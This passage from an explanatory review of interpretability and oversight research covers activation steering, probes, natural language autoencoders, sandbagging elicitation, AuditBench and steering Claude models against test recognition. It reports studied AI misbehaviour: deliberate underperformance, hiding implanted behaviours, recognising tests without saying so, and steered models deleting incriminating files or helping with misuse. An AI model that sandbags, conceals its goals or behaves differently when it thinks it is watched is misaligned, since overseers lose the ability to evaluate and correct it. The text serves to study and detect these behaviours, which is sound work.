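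Sadeghi and Becker tested directions from across their family on three models. They compared the directions at strengths with equal side effects, measured by how much the model's predictions changed on neutral sentences. Probing worked best at small or moderate values of λ, where the AUROC was 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the plain mean difference. Steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did.

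In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction matched the best probing direction or lay further towards the mean difference. Sentiment was a partial exception, because its best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this exception largely to using different texts for probing and steering. Either way, a probe's accuracy is weak evidence that steering along its direction will change what the model does.

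### Changing a state or pushing an answer

Better evidence comes from what the model does next with a changed activation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tests this with a task that has exact rules. A Qwen model reads a series of moves and writes the current state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers changed the part of the activation that represented this bit but left the written text alone. If the model computes from the changed value, it should apply the next move to the changed state, and the rules determine the expected result.

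The model did this 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random changes of the same kind. When the researchers swapped the next move, the result usually changed to match, so they hadn't just planted a fixed answer. They also copied in a state from another example where a different result had followed. Under the first set of rules, the model then applied the current move 80% of the time and repeated the other example's result 20% of the time.

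An ordinary steering vector on the same task had a similar effect on the model's output, producing the target result on 64.3% of new examples. But at most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that represented the state, so it wasn't directly writing a new state value in those directions. Later layers might still have converted it into a new value.

The researchers then turned to two more familiar tasks, changing verbs to the past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama. Each prompt contained ten examples with their answers shuffled, which hid the task from the model. As a reference, they replaced the final token's activation with the one from an unshuffled prompt, at a chosen layer and every layer after it. This produced the right answer on all 64 prompts for each model. The other interventions had these effects:

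| Intervention at the chosen layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the activation at that layer only | 1.4% of the reference effect | −1.5% |
| Add the steering vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the steering vector at its working strength | 54% | 82% |
| Length of the working vector compared with the natural change | 77 times | 26 times |

The "natural change" is the typical distance between the activations for the shuffled and unshuffled prompts. Neither the vector nor the real activation had much effect at a size the model would normally produce.

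The first row is less surprising than it looks, because the reference includes the last layer, where replacing the activation amounts to supplying the answer, and because later layers can still pick up the shuffled examples from earlier tokens when only one layer is replaced. The experiment also covers just one task and layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. But these limitations don't easily explain the lengths, which show that the vectors don't recreate the activation the model has at that point when it recognises the task. Subtracting the vector a few layers later also removed its task-specific effect, so the model doesn't seem to have turned it into a lasting state of its own.

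A steering vector meant to stop a model from siding with mistaken users could likewise make it disagree without changing how it judges research plans. The developer can record the model's activations on the plans with and without the user's opinion in the prompt, then compare the size of the difference with the length of the steering vector. This requires no labels. If the difference is typically 3 and the vector's length is 60, steering moves the activations 20 times as far as deleting the opinion would. The steered model's disagreement would then be weak evidence that it is judging the plans as if it had never seen the opinion.

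### Why outputs can't identify what changed

Even a vector of modest length leaves open which internal property it changed. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from an approximation that holds for weak steering:

output(h + αv) ≈ output(h) + αJv

The matrix J describes how strongly each output score responds to each number in the activation. If the later layers do not respond to a direction v₀, then Jv₀ = 0 and J(v + v₀) = Jv. Adding v plus any multiple of v₀ therefore gives the same outputs as adding v, so nobody can tell from the outputs which vector the developer added.

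A probe's reading may not show whether the change took hold. Suppose a developer adds α(v + v₀) to the model's activations, where v changes the outputs and v₀ has no effect on them. The reading of a linear probe with weights w then changes by α(w·v + w·v₀). If w·v is 2 and w·v₀ is −2, the reading stays the same, even though the outputs change just as they would with v alone. By adding other multiples of v₀, the developer could get almost any reading without affecting behaviour.

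Venkatesh and Kurapath tested steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, on two models. When they added a random direction at right angles to the vector, how strongly the replies showed the trait changed by an average of 0.12–0.13 standard deviations, below the 0.2 threshold under which they treat a difference as negligible. They also built vectors for the same trait by two methods. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54), but their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

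These experiments are weaker evidence than the argument. The random directions had length one, so adding them is a demanding test only if the original vector wasn't much longer. Two vectors can also have similar effects because both effects are small.

The argument also has a gap, because J differs from prompt to prompt. v₀ might have no effect on the later layers' output for arithmetic but change it for research plans. Two vectors could then produce the same model behavior on every easy case but different advice on the hard ones.

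### Turning activations into sentences

A probe answers only the question its builder had in mind. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that describes an activation without being given a question. It has two modules, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a short description z. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the reconstruction loss

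L = average of ‖h − reconstruction from z‖²

and researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The fraction of variance explained is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation h̄, and 1 if it recovers every activation exactly. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6–0.8, so they lost 20–40% of the variance.

A description can be false without raising the loss. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "confident" whenever the model was doubtful, and "doubtful" whenever it was confident. The reconstructor could learn the swapped meanings, and the loss would be the same. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general point that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

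Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reduce this risk by first training both modules on summaries written by another Claude model, which ties the words to their usual meanings. They also found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction, so the modules probably weren't using a hidden code.

False details are still common. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. These checks cover only claims about the text, because nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's reasoning is true.

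Part of the problem may be that the reconstructor outputs a single best guess. The descriptions "either high or low" and "anywhere across a wide range" can fit activations with the same average and spread, so they earn the same reward. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead models the whole range of activations that fit a description, which slowed the growth of invented claims during training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately and uses newly trained probes as a second way to read the activation.

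### Editing a description to test it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions are related to what the model does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and read the activation at the line break. The description suggested the model was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". They replaced the description's references to rabbits with references to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the two resulting activations as a steering vector.

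The edit worked about half the time. When the added vector was at least half as long as the activation itself, "rabbit" disappeared and the model usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but some lines were garbled. Replacing the activation outright with the reconstructed one had no effect on Opus 4.6, but worked on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning.

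Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the vector may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number, but a system message indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that raised the share of odd answers more than a random vector did. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour was fragile and didn't appear in the public version of the model.

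### Descriptions of a steered model

Applying a natural language autoencoder to a steered model can repeat the circular check. The verbalizer receives h + αv, the activation with the steering vector already added, and may just describe v. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) injected vectors for 58 concepts into a Qwen3 model and checked whether the descriptions mentioned the concepts. An autoencoder that received activations from many layers detected the vectors better than one that received a single later layer. But detecting a vector, like a self-report, only confirms that it was added, which the developer already knew.

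Another of their tests is much closer to the developer's question. They showed the model 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge then had to work out from the description whether the mark had caused the mistake. Scores improved during the first 100 training steps, but neither more training nor any of Bazzani and Mossing's improvements to the method raised them much further.

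They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They also cite Karvonen and co-authors, who found that such descriptions were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. A better way for the developer to learn whether a steered model's advice depends on the user's opinion is to reverse the opinion and ask again.

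The descriptions did reveal other things that the model couldn't report. For example, when asked for the native language of an essay's author, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. But a better reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a more useful description. With longer training, reconstruction kept improving while the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model had solved mathematics problems. Rewarding true claims made the descriptions more accurate, but also less sensitive to injected vectors.

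### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A fine-tuning edit can leave a trace in a model's activations even on text unrelated to the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. To put this difference into words, they inserted it into a prompt and looked at what the model predicted next. They also added an amplified version to the fine-tuned model's activations and read what it wrote. With this addition, for instance, a model trained on false facts about baking cakes began writing recipes in reply to unrelated requests.

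They gave these results to an AI investigator that didn't know what the training had been for. It identified the general purpose for 91% of 33 models, while an investigator that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many exchanges. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied an autoencoder to similar differences and recovered the secret word from most of the models trained to hide one. Unlike describing adapters, the autoencoder doesn't need training on labelled changes, though further training on activation differences improved the results.

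The traces seem to come from overfitting. When Minder and colleagues removed the trace from the activations of three models, all three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Adding one ordinary text to the training data for every fine-tuning document weakened the traces so much that the investigator could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. The added text also made one small Llama model learn the false facts less well, but it had much less effect on the other two models. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

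A successful edit can leave almost no trace in the model's activations, and a clear trace mainly shows what the training data was about. If the developer fine-tunes a model on arithmetic conversations to stop it from siding with mistaken users, a trace full of sums and corrections would show that the model had absorbed the conversations, but not whether it now contradicts only the users who are wrong. For a steering vector, comparing activations before and after the intervention is circular, because the difference at the steered layer is αv, the scaled vector that the developer added.

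### How far developers rely on these tools

AI developers already use activation readings in safety work, but not as proof. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text reveals less. Another is that the team needs to investigate incidents, including attacks by models on real computer systems, and the cause often depends on what the model was "thinking". Anthropic's monitors now use tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be its main safeguard. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a similar move towards practical problems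 by Google DeepMind's team in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Compute also limits how much of a model's work anyone can read. An autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. They mostly use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they then test by other means. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and later found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply.

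The developer could treat descriptions of the steered model in the same way. If the descriptions kept mentioning the famous laboratory behind one plan, the developer could attach that laboratory's name to the other plan and see whether the model's choice changed.

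## Testing the checks on models whose hidden behaviour is known

A developer needs to know how often any check they use on a steered model is right. They can find out by trying it on cases where somebody knows the answer and hides it from whoever runs the check.

### Hiding the answer from the check

Researchers can train a model organism, meaning a model with a known trait, such as agreeing with mistaken users. They then try to remove the trait, and a colleague who doesn't know whether they succeeded runs the check. Hase and colleagues similarly built an artificial world for testing edits, and other researchers have trained a model to mark when it recognises a test.

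The test has to include interventions that failed. Suppose 20 vectors remove the trait and 20 don't, and the check passes 19 of the working vectors and 12 of the failures. Anyone who tested it only on working vectors would think it was 95% accurate, although it passes more than half of the failures. Even if the check rejected all 20 failures, its true rate of passing failures could be as high as 14%.

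A model organism can also provide a reference on questions that nobody can label. Suppose the developer trains a copy of the model to side with users, which changes its answers on 300 of 1,000 pairs of research plans. A vector that removes the habit should bring the original answers back. If it restores 240 of the 300 and changes 30 of the other 700, the developer knows how much of the habit it removed and what else it disturbed. They still don't know whether the advice is good, since the original answers may be wrong. The original model may also have sided with some users already, and a vector that corrected this would score worse because its answers would differ from the originals.

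### Sandwiching

Another way to test the checks is to use questions that experts can grade but the people overseeing the model can't. Researchers call this sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. *Confirmation bias* (2025) traces the proposal to a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra, with a 2019 forerunner by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the first experiment, in which non-experts questioned a model in conversation and tried to get reliable answers and build justified confidence in them. Researchers can then improve this oversight technique and repeat the process. According to *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024), people working this way did better than either they or the model did alone. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive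 Oversight* (2026) measures a technique by the gap between results under non-expert and expert supervision.

To test a check on steering, the developer could use GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that *Safetywashing* (2024) lists among the standard materials for such experiments. Each prompt would include a user's opinion, which is right half the time. People without scientific training would compare the steered and unsteered answers, using a model judge or consistency tests, and estimate the change in accuracy. Suppose that, according to the answer key, the steering vector raised accuracy by 6 points in biology and lowered it by 6 in physics, but the overseers report a gain in both. Their check must be picking up something other than accuracy, perhaps a more confident tone. Experts can answer these questions, though, so applying the result to research plans means assuming,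 as with any test on easier cases, that the check behaves the same way on harder ones.

### Models that deliberately underperform

Model organisms are especially useful for studying sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Researchers often train a model to answer correctly only when its prompt contains a password. Entering the password reveals the model's true ability, so they can score a vector that is meant to restore it:

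gap recovered = (steered accuracy − locked accuracy) / (accuracy with password − locked accuracy)

If a model scores 4% when locked and 96% with the password, a vector that raises its score to 73% recovers 75% of the gap.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recorded activations with and without the password and took the direction w between the two averages, scaled to length one. Ordinary steering would add a fixed amount along w. They instead set the activation's position along w to τ, its average position when the password is present:

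h′ = h − (h·w)w + τw

Applying this at five layers recovered an average of 94–101% of the gap in each of 11 models, while a random direction recovered almost nothing. In one Qwen model, the activation's position was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the activation had moved about 61% of the way from the locked position to the unlocked one. Moving it to 0, 29% of the way, recovered only about a third of the gap.

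A score can be misleading even when the model's true ability is known. Le and colleagues also tested a model with an extra defence that disrupts its activations whenever the password is missing. Their method recovered 89% of the gap when scored by the probabilities of the answer letters. When the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the method recovered only 35% of the gap when only coherent answers were counted.

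### Activation Flow

An auditor investigating a real case of sandbagging has no password, and so can't record the activations that this method needs. In September 2026, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *Activation Flow*, replaced them with a small number of correct answers. The method has four steps:

1. Take between 1 and 40 labelled questions with four options each, and record the locked model's activation at the last token of each question.
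2. Set target scores for the options. The wrong options keep their scores, and the right one gets a score 5 above the highest of them.
3. Find one vector x that moves the scores towards their targets when added to all the activations.
4. Use the shifted activations in place of the honest ones to calculate w and τ. Repeat this at every layer and keep the layer that does best on the labelled questions.

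Step 3 uses the same kind of matrix J as Venkatesh and Kurapath's approximation. To change the scores by Δ, the method adds J⁺Δ to x. J⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of J, so J⁺Δ is the smallest vector with the required effect. The method does this 40 times, recalculating J each time. The most successful version uses only the five directions that affect the scores most.

The experiments covered three models and two kinds of lock, an instruction in the prompt and a small trained adapter with a password. With 40 labels, accuracy on new school science questions was:

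| Model and lock | Locked | Honest | Vector from honest activations, one layer | Activation Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompt | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Qwen, adapter | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.95 | at least 0.93 |
| Llama, prompt | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Llama, adapter | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Mistral, prompt | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Mistral, adapter | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.72 |

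Activation Flow raised average accuracy from 0.05 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 for fine-tuning on the same labels. The ordinary vector failed completely on the Mistral adapter and on another Qwen adapter, where its accuracy was at most 0.03 and Activation Flow's was 0.82. The vector changed only one layer, so changing several, as in the earlier work, might have helped.

The answer key also showed that a developer who compared versions on the labelled questions would have picked the worse one. The version that exactly reached its target scores got 92% of the labelled questions right but only 61% of new ones, while the five-direction version got 84% and 85%. With only one labelled question, a vector could learn just the letter of its answer. One locked model gave that letter on 65 of 100 new questions.

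The successful vectors were also nearly at right angles to the ordinary ones (median cosine similarity 0.05, ignoring sign), even though both kinds did about equally well on three of the locks. A check that compares a new vector with a known good direction could therefore reject a vector that works.

### Honesty steering and AuditBench

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) built an honesty vector for Llama 3.3 70B from 50 role-played situations. In each one, they told the model that it had made a particular mistake and instructed it either to admit this or to deflect. They used a classifier to find the boundary between honest and dishonest activations. Two of their methods steer only the tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side. One moves those activations to a fixed target, and the other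 reflects them across the boundary.

They also tried the vector on the 56 models in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Each model was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator questions each model and makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any of them matches the implanted behaviour.

| Test | Before | After (target, mirror) | What is known |
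|---|---|---|---|
| New role-played situations, score out of 100 | 24 | 77, 62 | The mistake described in the prompt |
| MASK, a test of honesty under pressure | 53.6% | 81.2%, 75.5% | What the model itself says it believes |
| Among Us, games won against steered liars | 49% | 95%, 80% | Who won |
| AuditBench, hidden behaviours found | 42–44% | 83–91% across both | The implanted behaviour |

A model judge compared each reply in the role-played situations with the recorded mistake, so the judge's errors could still affect the score. MASK checks whether the model contradicts its own stated beliefs, not whether those beliefs are true.

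The result of an Among Us game shows who won but not why. Herbster and colleagues attribute the extra wins to honesty, but the target method also lowered the model's MMLU score from 82.2% to 65.8%, so the steered players may simply have played worse. The mirror method lowered the score by only about 3 points, so its result is better evidence that honesty was the cause.

AuditBench has the clearest answer key, but it measures only whether the investigator found the hidden behaviour, not whether all the steered model's confessions were true. The honesty vector that Sheshadri and colleagues tried reduced the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3% across all the models. Models steered with it often produced false confessions, which sent the investigator after false leads. Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often an investigator would wrongly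 flag a model that has none. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) included harmless models to test this, and auditors who saw only the outputs wrongly flagged many of them and missed some of the sandbagging.

The new vector also succeeded only on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on example conversations were harder to audit. The average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary questioning by more than 2.1 points.

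### Whether implanted traits resemble ordinary ones

A check that works on models with implanted traits may still fail on ordinary models, because an implanted trait may be simpler or easier to find than one that arises in normal training. Le and colleagues accept that when a password switches a behaviour on and off, a direction separating the two states is "almost guaranteed by construction". They therefore used reinforcement learning to train another model, with no fixed password, to answer wrongly whenever its prompt suggested an evaluation. Their method still recovered 99% of the gap. But when the training applied to freely written answers, in three of four runs no version of the method worked while keeping the text fluent. A direction taken from prompted sandbagging also recovered about 0% of the gap in password-trained models. They leave open whether any of these results apply to sandbagging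 that arises naturally.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, an AI investigator with access to the traces left by fine-tuning did over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only chat with the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They gave small models harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food, in seven ways, and matched how often the models showed each habit. A tool that answers questions about activations led to the right habit 41.1% of the time on average, compared with 16.3% for models that had instead learned the habit from another model organism's replies and 10.8% when the researchers worked the habit into a model's normal preference training.

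Model organisms are useful for screening out weak checks, because if a check fails in an easier setting, there is little reason to trust it in a harder one. But a model organism isn't always the easier setting. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that implanting a trait can damage the model. One model trained to answer only yes or no about buying a car couldn't explain its decisions, which made it harder to audit. Across 19 organisms, those that kept more of their general knowledge tended to have habits that were easier to see through the logit lens (rank correlation 0.76). Researchers should therefore confirm that an organism still works normally before concluding that the check is at fault. Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the organism's weights with those of the original model, which can repair some of the damage but may weaken the trait.

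A failure is also evidence against only the version tested. Honesty steering failed in the first AuditBench result, but a later vector roughly doubled the investigator's success on some of the same models.

Some ordinary models withhold information that researchers can verify. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests Chinese models that their developers trained to withhold facts about sensitive topics, using 90 questions with known answers. The most effective ways to elicit the facts included removing the chat format, writing the start of the model's reply, and fine-tuning the model for honesty. The strongest techniques also worked on the much larger DeepSeek R1.

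Sycophancy makes this comparison easier because ordinary models already side with mistaken users. The developer can use arithmetic questions to run the same check on a model organism trained to be sycophantic and on an ordinary model. If the check catches 90% of failed steering vectors on the organism but only 60% on the ordinary model, the developer should use the lower figure when deciding how far to trust the check on research plans.

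## Steering models not to believe they are being tested

Before releasing a model, AI developers check whether it misbehaves when it has the chance, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic therefore repeats some of these tests while steering its Claude models not to believe they are being tested. Nobody can see whether the model still recognises the test, so Anthropic has no ground truth and has to judge the steering by indirect signs.

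This worry came up when Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception (Fortune, 2025).

### Two models with different results

The main steering experiment in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and risks, used 100 honeypots. These are invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in over 80% of them and misbehaved in none.

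The researchers picked 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent testing or unreality. Four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The other ten, including one that responded to fake or suspicious content, were features from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into separate components. The researchers then subtracted each direction from the activations at every token and reran the honeypots.

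Every steering vector reduced mentions of testing. Misbehaviour rose to 8–9% with the most effective ones, while most of the others gave 1–5% or none. Steering with ten random features reduced mentions less and caused no misbehaviour, which is evidence that the misbehaviour did not come from general disruption of the model. But the random vectors matched the length of the feature vectors and not that of the four vectors built from prompts, so they are a weaker control for those four. The researchers had also tuned the strength to get the largest visible effect without garbling the text, so 8–9% is the high end of results that the tuning had already raised.

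Anthropic concludes that recognising the tests was part of why Sonnet 4.5 behaved well, perhaps because it reminded the model of its ethical principles. The steering results could have other explanations. A vector might represent both testing and ethics, so that subtracting it weakens both. Anthropic considers this less likely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour. Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the deletion, which is unusual for unsteered Claude models when they misbehave. The unsteered model had refused without mentioning a test, so if the vector worked as intended, unspoken recognition of the test had affected the refusal.

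The effect also depended on the scenario. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned being tested. It never misbehaved on these prompts without steering, and did so in one or a few cases with steering. On a test about financial crimes, it never misbehaved, with or without steering.

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic stopped training on honeypot-like scenarios, which it suspected of encouraging evaluation awareness. The finished model still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. Steering again reduced the mentions, but misbehaviour barely rose. In automated audits, where another AI model sets up scenarios and questions the model, steering with random features had a similar but weaker effect, so part of the small rise came from general disruption. Two of three tests of harmful independent action showed no change. In the third, about blackmail, misbehaviour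 rose slightly with some of the vectors meant to reduce evaluation awareness, but not with the random ones.

Anthropic infers that evaluation awareness matters less to Opus 4.5's behaviour. It also warns that the vectors and tests differed from those for Sonnet 4.5, so the contrast between the models may come partly from the method. Each result has a reassuring reading and a worrying one:

| After steering | Reassuring reading | Worrying reading |
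|---|---|---|
| Fewer mentions, more misbehaviour (Sonnet 4.5) | The vector weakened the model's ethics or reasoning | The model had behaved well because it recognised the test |
| Fewer mentions, almost the same behaviour (Opus 4.5) | The model behaves well whether or not it recognises a test | The model still recognised the test but stopped saying so |

### Why spoken mentions are a poor measure

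Suppose a model recognises a share R of tests and mentions a share d of those it recognises. If it never mentions a test without recognising one, the share of tests it mentions is

M = R × d

If steering cuts the share of transcripts that mention being tested (M) from 80% to 10%, the model may believe it is being tested less often, with R falling from 90% to 11% while d stays at 89%. Or it may believe this as often as before but mention it less, with R staying at 90% while d falls from 89% to 11%. Steering would have succeeded only in the first case, but the transcripts would mention testing equally often in both.

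Comparisons between models suggest that R and d can move in opposite directions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, counted how often Claude models mentioned being tested and also asked them afterwards whether the interaction had been a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the results were:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
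|---|---|---|
| Recognised the test when asked | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Anyone who looked only at the second row would conclude that evaluation awareness had fallen by about four fifths. Anthropic reports that the institute found a milder version of this pattern one model generation earlier. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned testing in 17.1% of scenarios when it could reason first, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5, but it was 2–3% more accurate at telling tests from real use when asked.

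Asking the model doesn't measure R either, because the question may prompt it to consider whether it is being tested. A detection rate is also hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. The 45.5% therefore shows that Opus 4.6 could often identify a test when asked, but it might have done so far less often during the original task.

### Looking for recognition that the model doesn't mention

Anthropic tried to measure directly whether Opus 4.6 recognized tests without saying so. One of four steering vectors had a clear effect. It came from contrasting an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with an AI having an ordinary conversation. Subtracting this vector made the model mention being tested less often and made it more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions from a developer. Measured rates of blackmail, sabotage and sycophancy stayed near zero.

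Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the rise in misuse. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than the tests suggest. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse. In that case, it would also do this with real users, and the steering removed a safeguard that works outside tests too.

The researchers then used an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They applied it to 50 random tokens from each blackmail transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness of being tested if the oracle's answer for any token suggested it. Steering had almost eliminated spoken mentions of being tested. By this measure, it also made unspoken awareness much less common, but that awareness was still fairly common.

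This result supports the worrying reading of the Opus 4.5 experiment, but the counting rule makes the remaining awareness hard to interpret. If the oracle wrongly reported awareness for 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of 50 tokens in 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, of transcripts from a model that never recognised a test. A constant rate of false alarms wouldn't explain the fall after steering, but the fall is also hard to interpret because steering changes the activations that the oracle reads.

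Anthropic steered an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with three vectors, for recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. All three reduced mentions of being tested and moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly help with misuse. Average deception scores rose only because the grader's ratings shifted slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The third vector is the hardest to interpret because its prompts describe behaviour as well as observation, so Anthropic's defence of the Sonnet 4.5 vectors, that their prompts never mentioned behaviour, doesn't apply to it.

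The researchers looked for signs that Mythos Preview recognized tests without saying so. They used the verbalizer from a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. They left out audits that openly mentioned testing and read the activation just before each of the model's replies. They found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of replies, most of it unspoken, and unclear signs in another 9.4%. A probe built from prompts with and without statements such as "this is a test" agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so at least one of the two must have measured recognition poorly, but nobody could tell which one without labels.

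Later system cards continue to report the problem. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a secondary account, quotes a review in that card by Mythos Preview. The review lists a finding that suppressing evaluation awareness raised deception more in Opus 4.7 than in other recent models. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic mentions "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card underestimates this awareness, and that the card's evaluators may share assumptions because most come from the same family of models. For Mythos 5, Anthropic again found significant evaluation awareness that the model didn't always mention, and introduced more detailed ways to measure it.

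### Making the test more or less realistic

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check their readings of evaluation awareness against the truth, because nobody can observe what the model believes. Instead they vary the input. A model should suspect a test more often in an artificial scenario than in a real conversation, so a good measure of suspicion should be higher in the artificial scenario. Their descriptions mentioned evaluation more often for test transcripts than for real use, and less often after they rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

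The audit of Mythos Preview included a similar comparison. In 465 transcripts of real internal coding work, Anthropic found signs of test awareness in 7 of about 2,700 replies (0.3%). This suggests that false alarms are rare in ordinary coding, but the audits also covered more dramatic subjects, such as shutdowns and uranium sales. Anthropic accepts that false alarms might be more common in real conversations with higher stakes. Rewriting the same scenario is a better comparison because the subject stays the same.

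Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that their method can identify unspoken awareness. The evidence is reasonable for averages over many transcripts, but it doesn't establish what the descriptions respond to. A verbalizer that detected only artificial writing, such as invented company names and convenient coincidences, would also report less awareness after a realistic rewrite, even if the model had never inferred from those details that it was being tested.

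Steering doesn't change the scenario's text, so a verbalizer that detects artificial writing could keep reporting awareness after the model had stopped recognising the test. A researcher would then reject a steering vector that worked. Checking whether this happens requires a label for what the model recognised in each conversation.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026) supplies such a label. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most discussion of tests and of the symbol from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers. A prompt identified the model as a member of that family.

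The marker's frequency depended strongly on what the model was told. On a set of harmful requests, the marker appeared in 5.0% of answers normally and in 94.3% when the prompt called the conversation an evaluation. When the prompt said the conversation wasn't an evaluation, the marker appeared in less than 1% of answers on every set of questions tested this way.

The researchers also steered the model towards believing that it was in real use, so they could compare steering with a plain statement:

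| Questions | Marker rate, no steering | Steered towards real use | Told that it isn't an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 99.7% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 63.2% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
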